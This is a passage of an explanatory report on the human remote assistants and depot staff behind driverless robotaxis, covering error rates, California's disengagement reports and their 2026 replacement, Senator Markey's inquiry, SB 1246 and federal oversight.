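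Even a low error rate could produce many mistakes. If Waymo's 70 assistants on duty each answered 60 requests an hour, the illustrative capacity used earlier, they would give about 706,000 answers a week. If one in 10,000 were wrong, that would be about 70 mistakes a week. Most would be harmless, such as a misjudged cabin check, so a useful error rate would be broken down by type of question. For school buses, it would measure how often assistants said the signals were off when they were on.

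### Speed and accuracy

Waymo told Markey that it measures assistants by "correctness and handling time." Motional similarly measures whether an assistant completes the interaction successfully and how long it takes to connect and resolve the request. It makes sense to measure speed as well as correctness, because slow answers hold up traffic and require more staff. But an assistant who spends five more seconds looking for a stop arm will score worse on time, and may score no better on correctness if the first impression was right.

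A supervisor can also see faster handling times much sooner than an increase in mistakes. Suppose an assistant answers 400 requests a day and the supervisor checks one in 50. Over a month of 21 working days, the supervisor checks 168 answers. If the assistant gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, the supervisor should expect to find an average of 0.17 mistakes a month. If the assistant hurries and the error rate doubles, the average rises to 0.34. The supervisor will most likely find no mistakes in either case, but can see the faster handling time on the first day.

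Waymo may check risky interactions far more often than this example assumes. Its rule that an assistant loses certification after any mistake gives assistants a strong incentive to be careful, but it could also discourage them from reporting mistakes that nobody else has noticed. Aurora says it investigates how errors happen and may change its tools or procedures as a result. That seems better if the question on the screen contributed to the mistake, because retraining one assistant wouldn't change the question that other assistants see.

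May Mobility turns interactions that could have gone better into training simulations. A company could simulate a school bus with one stop arm hidden to measure assistants' mistakes without waiting for them to happen on the street. It could also vary the time allowed for an answer to see how much a few more seconds improve accuracy.

Allowing extra time for school bus questions would add little work. If they made up 1 percent of answered requests and Waymo allowed 30 seconds for each instead of 10, average handling time across all requests would rise by 0.2 seconds. From an average of 30 seconds, that is less than 1 percent more work, or about half an assistant in a pool of 70. Waymo could exempt these questions from its time targets and keep the targets for cabin checks, where a wrong answer rarely endangers anyone.

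## California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test automated vehicles on public roads to report disengagements, or switches out of autonomous mode. A mistake like the one in Austin would not have appeared in these reports even if it had happened in California, because the car never stopped driving itself. Journalists and advocates ranked the companies by test miles per reported disengagement. In April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that replace the reports with other measures, none of which counts requests for remote help.

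### What the rule counted

The California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when a failure of the technology is detected, when safe operation requires the safety driver to take immediate manual control, or, in a car with nobody at the wheel, when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires shutting the system off. Under this definition, a company does not have to report a safety driver taking over to park for lunch, even though that also ends autonomous mode.

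Every company with a permit to test, with or without safety drivers, had to file a report by January 1 covering the 12 months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the report gave the type of road, a plain-language description of the cause, and whether the technology, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. The report also listed each test car's autonomous miles by month.

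The rule's wording leaves out both passenger service and remote assistance, though it doesn't explicitly exempt either. The rule requires reports from companies authorized to test, and California licenses service to the public under a separate deployment permit. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) confirms that companies don't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit. The reports also exclude driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation.

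California's disengagement reports omitted remote assistance because a test car stays in autonomous mode when it receives advice. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Definitions*, that mode lasts as long as the technology performs the driving task, whether or not a person supervises it. But a remote operator who shut the system off for a safety reason would have caused a reportable disengagement, so the rule lists remote operators among those who can initiate one.

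### The last annual figures

In the year to November 30, 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from an advocacy group, gives these figures from the DMV's data for three companies that account for about half of that distance:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
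|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog used the figures to argue against Uber, which plans robotaxis with Nuro's technology. It claimed in its headline that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention, but 646 miles is the average distance between disengagements. If disengagements came at random, about a third of the stretches between them would be longer than 700 miles.

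Nuro's results got much worse. A year earlier it had reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles, or one every 2,044 miles, and the change is too large to be due to chance. The software may have deteriorated, but Nuro was preparing for a service in San Francisco with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, so it may have been testing a new vehicle or driving on harder streets.

By this measure Zoox did three times as well as Waymo, although Waymo was already running a far larger driverless service. The reports leave out most of that service. A year of California test driving equals less than 3 percent of the "first 127 million fully autonomous miles" that Waymo cited in a statement quoted by Futurism. By February 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving more miles each week than a year of California testing covers, though not all of them were in California.

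As a company moves from testing to service, the reports cover less of its driving. The remaining test miles probably involve new software, new vehicles or new areas, where trouble is more likely. This may be why Waymo's average fell from about 30,000 miles per disengagement in 2020 to 19,000 in 2025. The software is unlikely to have become a third worse in that period, since Waymo also took the drivers out of thousands of cars.

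### What can produce a good number

Each company judged for itself whether safety had required a takeover. Suppose a safety driver brakes for a cyclist whom the car might have avoided. One company reports the takeover because the driver thought it necessary. Another replays the scene in simulation, finds that the car would have missed the cyclist, and doesn't report it. Suppose both companies had 1,000 takeovers in a million miles, and the first reported them all while the second reported only the 50 in which its simulation predicted a collision. The first would show one disengagement every 1,000 miles and the second one every 20,000.

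The DMV seems to have written the new rules with this practice in mind. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which sets out the testing rules, requires companies to report system failures whatever their simulations predict about the outcome. In February 2020, Claims Journal reported a similar complaint from Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive, who wanted policymakers to specify when a safety driver should take control.

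The averages also mix easy and hard roads. In 2019 Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also tested in suburbs or on freeways. For example, a hypothetical company A drives only in the city and disengages every 5,000 miles. Company B's cars are worse, disengaging every 4,000 miles in the city, but they drive 80 percent of their miles on freeways, where they disengage every 40,000 miles. B's overall average is about 14,300 miles, nearly three times A's. Outsiders could not correct for this, because companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven.

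A company that expected poor numbers could test outside California. According to Claims Journal, Arizona and Florida became centers for testing partly because they had no disclosure requirements. Aurora drove only 13,429 fully autonomous miles on the roads in 2019 while it was moving much of its testing into simulation, where it ran more than 750,000 tests a day. Tesla reported a single 12-mile autonomous trip near its headquarters that year, with no disengagements. Apple's average distance between disengagements rose from one mile to 118 in a year when it sharply cut its test driving. Its cars may have improved that much, but it may also have stopped running its hardest tests.

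Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, raised a more serious concern that the measure could make testing less safe. He told the reporter that judging a company by its disengagement rate puts pressure on safety drivers just when they should be deciding whether to intervene. At 25 mph, a car travels another 18 feet if the driver hesitates for half a second. Waymo's instructions seem to have left that decision to drivers. Waymo (2022) wrote that its specialists in San Francisco could take over "when they felt appropriate". Leaving it to them is safer, but it works only if the company doesn't hold the takeovers against the driver.

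Averages based on few disengagements are imprecise. If disengagements occur at random, Zoox's 20 are compatible with a true average of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. For Waymo's 174, the range is about 16,600 to 22,400. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two companies, but a few more disengagements could have changed Zoox's average considerably. Cruise reported no disengagements in 6,365 miles of driverless testing in 2021. A car that disengaged every 2,100 miles on average would have had about a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a disengagement.

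### Why anyone defended the reports

The companies publicly criticized the measure around the time the DMV published the 2019 figures in February 2020. In a blog post that January, Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, called the report "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV" and dismissed as a myth the idea that disengagements showed whether a vehicle was ready for commercial service. When the figures came out, Waymo, which averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement, wrote that disengagements gave no relevant insight into what its system could do.

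Both companies had an interest in avoiding a public ranking, but neither was making excuses for a bad year. Cruise's average had just risen 134 percent, to 12,221 miles per disengagement, and Waymo's was higher. A DMV spokesman agreed with them, telling Claims Journal that the reports were not meant for comparing companies, whose goals and test conditions differed.

Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in automated vehicles, found some of the objections valid and others "disingenuous," because the companies were not explaining their disengagements adequately. This seems fair, since the rule already asked for enough detail that a non-technical reader could understand what had happened, and Waymo and Cruise could have added the speed, the traffic and the reason the driver took over. Vogt suggested that companies and regulators review large volumes of raw video instead. The DMV might well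 have learned more that way, but the public would have had no reports to read.

The main argument for the reports was the lack of an alternative. Claims Journal called them the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. In 2018, Consumer Watchdog had similarly told Automotive Testing Technology International that crash and disengagement reports gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology". It wanted companies to keep disclosing this information once their cars carried the public. California did not extend disengagement reports to deployed cars, so the reports stopped covering most of Waymo's driving just as large numbers of people began to ride.

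The reports were more useful for learning about incidents than for ranking companies. A company's descriptions could show, for instance, that its cars had trouble with construction zones, even if its average was meaningless. A sudden change at one company, such as Nuro's, also gave outsiders a reason to ask what had happened. Both uses depended on a legal duty to publish. Waymo and its competitors still keep their rates of remote assistance confidential, so the DMV had good reason to doubt that they would publish a better measure voluntarily.

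### Thirty interventions a day

Senator Markey cited a former Waymo worker's account of about 30 interventions a day. *It Turns Out That Humans Are Secret Weapon for Autonomous Vehicle Startups* (2021), Insurance Journal's reprint of the Reuters article, says the worker was a safety driver in San Francisco road tests. He was not a remote assistant, so his interventions were not answers to requests for help.

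The comparison predates Markey. *A secret weapon for self-driving car startups*, another reprint of the article, puts Waymo's figure of 21 disengagements in 628,838.5 miles directly after the worker's account. But the worker was describing 2021, and Waymo's figure is for 2020. He drove in dense city traffic, while Waymo's California total may have included many easier miles. The software was also changing. Waymo wrote that it drove more than 2.7 million autonomous miles in San Francisco in 2021 while introducing a new version of its technology.

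These differences probably explain only a small part of the gap. If the worker covered 100 miles a day, which is a guess, he intervened every 3.3 miles on average. Waymo's average distance between disengagements in 2020 was about 9,000 times as long. Even if city streets and new software made takeovers 100 times as frequent, a 90-fold gap would remain.

The rest of the gap is most likely due to Waymo not counting every takeover. Its safety drivers could take over whenever they thought it appropriate, but the company had to report only takeovers that safety required or that followed a failure. If a driver braked early because a truck ahead was moving oddly, Waymo could reasonably decide that the car would have handled the situation safely and leave the takeover out of its report.

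The worker mentioned cars that did not stop fast enough for red lights or for vehicles ahead that braked suddenly. A takeover to avoid running a red light sounds very much like one that safe operation requires. Waymo may have concluded from simulations that the cars would have stopped in time, or the worker may have taken over earlier than he needed to. He was also just one anonymous person, and his days may have been unusually bad. The takeover logs for his shifts, together with Waymo's reason for excluding each event, would show whether the takeovers should have been reported.

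Even if every company applied the rule in the same way, disengagement reports would still leave out remote assistance sessions in which the system stayed in control. At the rate Cruise gave for 2023, one session every four or five miles, its 6,365 driverless miles in 2021 would have included roughly 1,300 to 1,600 sessions. Cruise could have truthfully reported no disengagements if the system stayed in control throughout. Its actual rate of assistance in 2021 is unknown and cannot be inferred from the disengagement report.

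Removing the safety driver can reduce the number of disengagements even if the software does not improve. A safety driver who doubts the car will take over, and the company may have to report the disengagement. In the same situation, a driverless car can stop and request help. If a remote assistant confirms that the lane is open, the car continues in autonomous mode and the request goes unreported.

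### What replaced the reports in 2026

The California DMV's new rules, approved on April 28, 2026, removed disengagement reporting. The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had opposed an expansion of the reports and asked for a measure tied more closely to safety. The DMV adopted that idea in a revised draft and took comments on it until December 18, 2025, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

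The DMV now describes the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's text was much narrower. If companies reported routine takeovers anyway, the old counts contained a lot of noise, but if they followed the text, the DMV was fixing a problem that didn't exist. Waymo, at least, evidently didn't read the rule as the DMV now describes it, because reporting thirty takeovers a day would have produced far more than 21 disengagements in a year.

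Companies with testing permits must now file four new kinds of report:

| Report | What a company must report | Does remote assistance appear? |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A safety driver takes over because of a malfunction | No |
| Immobilizations | A driverless car gets stuck in a travel lane and someone must retrieve or drive it | Yes, as a detail of the incident |
| Hard braking | The automated driving system brakes sharply on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | No |
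| Miles traveled | Autonomous miles for each vehicle | No |

A reportable system failure is a malfunction, including degraded performance, that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its share of the driving. This definition may leave out some events that the old rule covered. For example, a car whose sensors and software all work as designed might misjudge a gap in traffic, leading the safety driver to brake. The old rule clearly covered this if safety required the takeover. Under the new rule, a company could argue that the misjudgment was not a malfunction. The company still makes that judgment itself, so the oldest criticism of disengagement reports also applies to their replacement.

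In other ways the new reports are better. Companies must file them monthly instead of yearly, and must give the time of each failure and its coordinates to four decimal places, which locates it to within about 40 feet. The DMV can also demand up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the failure. But the mileage reports still don't separate city streets from freeways, so nobody outside the company can calculate failures per mile for each type of road.

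The measure of hard braking leaves companies the least room for judgment, because software can find these events in the logs without anyone deciding whether they mattered. Companies must report any event in which the system slows the car by at least 3 meters per second, about 7 mph, while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. Braking that hard can throw a loose bag off a seat. The 35 mph threshold leaves out slower streets, though, where robotaxis probably do much of their driving. A car may also brake hard for a good reason, such as a child running into the road.

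Immobilization reports come closest to covering remote help. Companies must state how long the car stood, whether remote assistance was among the efforts to move it, and how it left. They must also note whether several of their cars were stuck within 50 meters of one another, which would have been useful to know about San Francisco's blackout. But a stop counts as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve the car, or if a person at the scene or a remote driver has to drive it, so a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes, receives advice and drives off does not count.

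By Waymo's count, 64 of its 1,593 stops during the December 2025 blackout ended with someone moving the car by hand. Only those 64, or 4 percent, would have counted as immobilizations under the new definition. The rest would have gone unreported to the DMV, including stops in which a car waited for an overloaded remote assistant.

The form is also inconsistent with the definition. It lists a remote assistant's command as one way to move a stuck car, yet a stop that ends with such a command doesn't seem to count as an immobilization. This matters for Waymo's 2 mph tool for moving a stopped car. The stop is reportable if the DMV regards using the tool as remote driving, but if it accepts Waymo's view that it isn't, the company could leave the stop out, even though the form has an entry that fits it.

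Under the rules, the four duties start 120 days after the rules took effect. Counting from April 28, that was August 26, 2026, so September was the first full month, with most of its reports due on October 15. The last disengagement reports end on November 30, 2025, and the new rules don't require any for the months after that. Unless the DMV collects the data in some other way, there appear to be almost nine months of test driving that neither system covers.

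In the DMV's February summary of the proposal, the requirements to report miles, system failures and immobilizations also covered vehicles in service. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's guide to the final rules, notes that the duties vary by permit type. Reporting mileage and immobilizations from deployed fleets would fill the largest gap in the old system, which left out Waymo's passenger service. These data would still not show how often a moving car requested human guidance.

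California could have required companies to report a monthly total of requests and answers. This would have taken almost no new measurement, since Waymo already breaks down its requests by city and time of day to plan staffing. The new rules require companies to describe how they decide how many assistants to keep available, but the description need not include the number of requests. Covington points out that the state's utilities commission has separate requirements, which remain unchanged. The commission's "stoppage events" include stops of two minutes or more that end with outside help, even if nobody has to drive the car away. Its reports therefore remain a better source on remote assistance for robotaxis in California than anything the DMV collects, even though companies redact them heavily.

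## The Senate inquiry and the new rules on remote staff

California's new reports leave out the number of requests for help, and the companies also withheld it from a senator who asked. On February 3, 2026, Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often remote staff help the vehicles, where the staff work, what qualifications they have and how long signals take to reach them. At a committee hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of the company's assistants work overseas.

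All seven companies replied in writing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. On March 31, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published a report on the replies and a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, and promised legislation.

### Reasons for withholding the number

The report's first finding is that every company refused to disclose how often its remote staff intervene. The report doesn't quote their reasons, but Waymo, in its letter, called the raw number of requests "not material" and claimed confidentiality for related figures. A company could also object that the industry has no common way of counting.

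Confidentiality is a reasonable concern, up to a point. Competitors could use a series of request rates to see how fast a company's software was improving and roughly what its remote staff cost, though a single rate, such as one answered request every ten miles, wouldn't show them how to build a better car. Companies have still given out similar information when they had to or when it suited them. Cruise disclosed a session rate in 2023, and Pony.ai tells investors how many vehicles one assistant can cover. Publishing request rates six months late would remove much of their value to competitors.

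The claim "not material" is harder to defend now that California requires companies to explain how they decide the number of assistants to have available. A regulator can't tell whether that explanation makes sense without knowing how many requests come in and how long they take.

The lack of a common count is a problem, as the example of the invented fleet in the first section showed. But regulators can define one, as California did when it specified to the half second what counts as hard braking. Until they do, each company could publish its own definition with its number.

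The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent help undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. That goes too far for vehicles that receive only advice and still do all the driving. The argument is stronger for Tesla, whose staff can take direct control. Tesla didn't say how often they do so, which would help show how much of the driving the software does.

### How long signals take

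The companies were more forthcoming about network delays. The table gives the figures in Markey's report, in milliseconds.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, American centers | 150 | Not listed |
| Nuro | 200 | Not listed |
| Waymo, overseas centers | 250 | Not listed |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to assistant, 80 back | Not listed |
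| Zoox | Not listed | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | None provided | None provided |

Markey's office says the average delays range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and concludes that each company has set its own threshold for safety. But the ranking depends on what the companies measured. Motional appears slowest when delay is measured one way, but its round trip between vehicle and assistant takes 380 milliseconds, compared with 500 for Waymo's overseas assistants if their delay is the same in both directions.

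The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The research applies most clearly to Tesla, which allows remote driving but gave no figure for its delay.

Waymo argued that delay matters less when staff give advice than when they drive. Markey's office pointed out that Waymo's delays are two-thirds longer overseas, but the extra 100 milliseconds is short compared with the time an assistant needs to look and decide. The office also warned that dangerous situations can arise within tenths of a second. If a car needed advice that quickly, no person could look and reply in time, even with no network delay.

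Rare bad connections are a better reason to worry. At 25 mph, a car travels 18 feet during May Mobility's worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds, and a frozen picture could mislead an assistant for much longer. A useful standard would limit how old the picture may be when the assistant answers. It would also cover how long a request waits for a free assistant, which mattered far more than network speed during San Francisco's power cut.

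### Staff abroad and their licenses

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants overseas. They make up about half of its assistants and must hold a local driver's license, but they do not need an American one. Motional also has a few remote staff without American licenses, but only because physical disabilities prevent them from getting one.

Markey's office calls the license a basic safety requirement because traffic rules differ between countries. An American license is still a fairly weak guarantee. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus worked in Michigan, and someone licensed in Michigan hasn't necessarily passed a test on Texas law. The test also doesn't measure whether a person can interpret traffic cones on a screen. Waymo's training and certification may be more relevant, but the company hasn't published evidence that they work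 equally well at every center.

Comparing assistants' error rates on the same types of question in Michigan, Arizona and the Philippines would help settle this. If the rates were similar, Waymo would have a good case for keeping its policy. The comparison would not address the report's other concern, that foreign laws may govern data handled overseas.

### What California requires now

The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last revised draft of the state's April 2026 rules before adoption, requires companies with driverless cars to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The limit has applied since July 1, 2026, to a dedicated phone line and a voice device in each car. It comes from a 2024 state law, AB 1777.

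The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes this as a duty to "respond" within 30 seconds. The rule's text requires a person who knows the car's situation to answer within that time, but does not require anyone to clear the street that quickly. Companies must also have staff who can immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

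Meeting the limit should cost little if the staff who answer the line have no other job. On the day of the San Francisco power cut, dispatchers' 31 calls to Waymo lasted 156 minutes in total, most of it on hold. If all of that time had been conversation and all the calls had come within four hours, three people could have answered about 97 percent of them immediately, according to the Erlang C formula.

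A fire captain must now be able to reach a person within 30 seconds, but the rules set no limit on how long a car may wait for a remote assistant. A car stopped at a traffic light that has lost power can wait ten minutes for help without the company breaking the 30-second rule.

Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, although the cars may take longer to get out. This rule suits a building fire, but in a blackout it could make things worse at first, because departing cars would have to cross more intersections with dark signals and might request help at each one.

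The draft sets different requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. The table compares them and adds the location rule in Senate Bill 1246, the state law signed in September.

| Requirement | Remote drivers | Remote assistants |
|---|---|---|
| License | Valid for the vehicle type, held for three years | Any valid driver's license |
| Driving record | Limits on violations, injury crashes and drunk driving | None |
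| Training and certification for each type of task | Yes | Yes |
| Company must describe how it manages fatigue | Yes | No |
| Must work in the United States, from July 2028 | Yes | No |

The DMV confirmed to lawmakers that foreign licenses count as valid, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo's assistants in the Philippines therefore qualify. Until July 2028, the state's rules would apparently also let a company employ remote drivers abroad.

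It is less clear whether a company must tell the DMV who its assistants are. The committee's paper says it must, and the DMV's announcement mentions permits for both drivers and assistants. But the numbering in the January draft suggests the DMV deleted this duty for assistants and kept it for remote drivers. Either way, companies must keep a record of which assistants are certified for which requests.

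The draft also gives assistants one power beyond advice. They must be able to stop a car in its current path and keep it there, without the car doing anything in autonomous mode. This command would be pointless if the car could reject it the way it can reject a suggested route. A mistaken stop could therefore leave a car blocking a lane, however good its software is.

The DMV can now enforce its rules without suspending a company's permit, by reducing the number of cars, the area they serve or their hours. When Cruise had repeated trouble in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent cut in the company's fleet. The new power would let the DMV order the kind of reduction Zoox makes by choice when its tacticians are too busy. But to act before stopped cars fill the streets, the department would need current data on requests for help, which companies don't have to send.

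### Senate Bill 1246

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on September 30, 2026. Most of its requirements start on July 1, 2028, so a blackout before then would fall under the weaker rules already in force.

Conklin (2026) pointed out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, an article for the League of California Cities, that companies had no legal duty to provide help at the scene when their cars crashed or blocked a street. The new law requires them to dispatch a "local incident technician", someone who can move or tow the car, immediately after learning of such an incident or when an emergency official asks. The DMV must set guidelines for how quickly technicians should arrive.

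The law's rule on location is much narrower than in an earlier version of the bill. That version required remote assistants, remote drivers and technicians all to work in the United States and hold California licenses, according to a release from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's author. According to a later release from his office, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*, the requirement applies only to remote drivers.

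The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), keeps that limit. A remote driver must be in the United States and hold a license valid for driving in California. The law defines remote drivers and remote assistants separately, much as SAE does. These definitions cover only the chapter on incident response, and the location rule is in another chapter. But the DMV's rules draw much the same distinction, so a court would probably apply it to the location rule too.

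The legislature goes further in the bill's findings, stating that people "providing remote input" to vehicles must also be in the United States because longer distances can mean longer delays. That would include Waymo's overseas assistants, but a finding explains why lawmakers acted and does not by itself impose a duty. As things stand, the rule would apparently require no change at any of the seven companies, since Waymo says its overseas assistants never drive.

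Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the ratio had no connection to how many requests vehicles make per hour, trip or mile. That objection is right for ordinary days. The ratio would have required 1,000 people on duty for Waymo's whole fleet in February, instead of 70. At the illustrative wage of $30 an hour, this would cost $10 per vehicle per hour, compared with about 70 cents at Waymo's actual ratio.

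The rejected ratio looks much less excessive in a blackout. The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars could send up to 500 requests a minute at dark traffic signals. If each request took 30 seconds, at least 250 assistants would be needed to keep the queue from growing, and the ratio would have required 333. But it makes little sense to keep that many people on duty all year for a few blackouts.

The law instead requires companies to have enough staff for remote drivers or assistants to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents for which their support is requested." They must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they plan for. The staffing duty doesn't apply when a wider telecommunications failure cuts a vehicle's connection.

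The law doesn't make clear whether a request from a car counts as one of these "calls or incidents". The sentence appears in the part about the emergency telephone line, which suggests that it covers only officials' calls. But it mentions remote assistants, and the sentence before it concerns remote assistance sessions. If requests from cars do count, a queue like the one in December 2025 would violate the law even if every official got through at once. The law also doesn't define "immediately". The DMV should settle both questions before July 2028.

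Companies could comply with the broader reading by hiring more people, reducing requests for help or running fewer cars. That reading seems better than a fixed ratio, because a company with more reliable software could employ fewer assistants.

The law also covers failures that stop many cars at once. A company must immediately tell local authorities the location and condition of the affected cars, and send technicians to any it can't recover remotely. The law's definition of these failures covers those arising from "a shared operational system," which probably includes an overloaded pool of assistants.

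Cities and counties can sue for up to $5,000 for each violation of the dispatch and notification duties, and up to $10,000 for each car that interferes with emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. The 30 minutes start with the request, so they might not begin while an official is on hold. This makes the limit on pickup times important for enforcing the penalty too. The main check on the staffing duty is weaker. The DMV can't renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies.

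Companies must send the DMV quarterly records of technicians' response times and of how they handled immobilizations, obstructions, crashes and officials' requests. The DMV must publish summaries for each company. The summaries should show which companies clear streets quickly but won't show how often an assistant prevented a blockage by answering a car in time.

### Federal action

NHTSA already requires crash reports under its standing general order. Covington notes that this order overlaps with California's new reporting duties. The Assembly committee counted 927 crashes reported by automated vehicle companies in the 12 months before its June 2026 hearing. It also counted 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths since reporting began in 2021. These reports leave out mistakes that cause no crash, as the Austin case showed.

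Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), an article by lawyers at Holland & Knight, describes three other federal steps. One is a July 8, 2026 letter in which NHTSA told developers it had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders." The agency told them to make fixing this a priority and said it would continue to use its enforcement powers. The letter sets no staffing standard, but it puts companies on notice that NHTSA regards a blocked ambulance as a safety problem even without a collision.

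The Department of Transportation's national strategy, published on September 3, also adds no binding obligations. It announces an early round of consultation on performance standards for automated driving systems. Such standards could eventually cover when a vehicle must request help, but the article doesn't list remote staff among the planned topics.

The third step is a bill that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in August. It would require a round-the-clock emergency hotline and give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how vehicles support emergency workers. The Holland & Knight lawyers think Congress is unlikely to act on it this session.

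Markey's planned bill would deal more directly with remote assistance. In March, when he was still drafting it, his office said it would set standards for where staff work, their qualifications and network delays, with "robust reporting requirements." The November article describes other federal measures but doesn't mention this bill, which is weak evidence that it hadn't advanced far.

Zoox's exemption already includes a rule on where its remote operators work, but that condition doesn't bind other companies.

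### What companies still don't have to publish

None of these state or federal rules requires a robotaxi company to publish how often its cars request help, how many requests people answer or how long the cars wait. California's utilities commission and NHTSA have collected related data, but little of it is public.

Five figures would be enough to compare how much help fleets receive and whether they have enough staff to provide it. The example below uses two invented companies that each report one week of driverless service.

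| Published figure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Assistant-hours on duty | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Answered requests | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Average handling time | 60 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Wait exceeded by 1 percent of requests | 20 seconds | 4 minutes |

Both companies drive 333 miles per assistant-hour, so they would look equally good on a staffing ratio, even though A's cars receive an answer every 20 miles on average and B's every five. B's assistants spend 74 percent of their time handling requests, compared with 28 percent at A, so B has much less spare capacity when something goes wrong.

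Companies need common definitions for these figures, starting with what counts as an answered request. The wait should run until the answer arrives or the car stops needing it, so that requests the car withdraws after a long delay still count. Companies should list the jobs they include in assistant-hours and report cars with safety monitors separately. Waymo, at least, already collects much of this data.

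These figures wouldn't show whether the answers were right. An outside auditor would need to check a random sample of answers, with extra checks for questions about school buses, railroad crossings and red lights. Error rates calculated by the companies themselves would be hard to compare, because companies may disagree about what counts as a mistake.

Publishing request rates could also create a bad incentive, like the one Chris Urmson saw in disengagement rates. A company judged by its request rate might make its cars less likely to request help. Regulators should therefore publish the five figures alongside crashes and traffic violations per mile, and not treat a low request rate alone as evidence of safety.

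## Who does the work behind a driverless ride

Remote assistants are probably a minority of the people who keep a robotaxi fleet running, though they get most of the attention. Besides driving, a taxi driver cleans the car, refuels it, reminds passengers about seat belts and talks to the police after a crash. A company that removes the driver has to give each of these tasks to someone else, automate it or leave it to the passenger.

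### Splitting up the driver's job

In *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (2023), Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston of George Washington University examined who takes over a driver's tasks in a robotaxi service. They took 11 rides in a public service and interviewed 13 experts on automated vehicles. They found that service technicians clean and charge the cars and download their data, field support agents go out to incidents, and tele-assistants respond to requests from both passengers and cars. Helping a passenger with a disability was harder to reassign. One interviewee knew of very little technology that could replace "the people helping people part of it."

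The researchers concluded that robotaxi companies resemble old taxi companies more than they resemble Uber, because they must pay for vehicles and staff. Uber drivers supply their own cars and vacuum them in unpaid time, work that a robotaxi company has to pay someone to do.

A later study, *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026), added government data on occupations and named three patterns: distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* in Market Business News, explains that companies distribute some tasks among several roles, consolidate others into one new or larger job, and scaffold the automated system by creating further roles to support it. The tele-assistant who helps both a lost passenger and a car that needs help seems a good example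 of consolidation. The study does not estimate how many people the industry will employ.

### Depot work

In San Francisco, Waymo's depot staff work for a contractor, Transdev. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed one of them, identified as "Robotaxi Handler," for Bay Area Current, a left-wing local magazine. According to Guillaud's French account of the interview, *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (2026), handlers inspect the cars and clean their sensors while they charge. They also move recorded data to external storage and check that software updates have installed. For many technical faults, they switch the car off and turn it back on 30 minutes later. Sometimes a car won't leave until someone moves it forward a few inches.

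Cars arriving at a depot can block those trying to leave. The worker described fifty cars stuck at once while passersby shouted threats at the staff. Transdev and Waymo discourage handlers from intervening, the worker said, because they want the cars to learn to clear jams on their own. To move a car, a handler has to climb in, press several buttons to disengage it and enter a reason.

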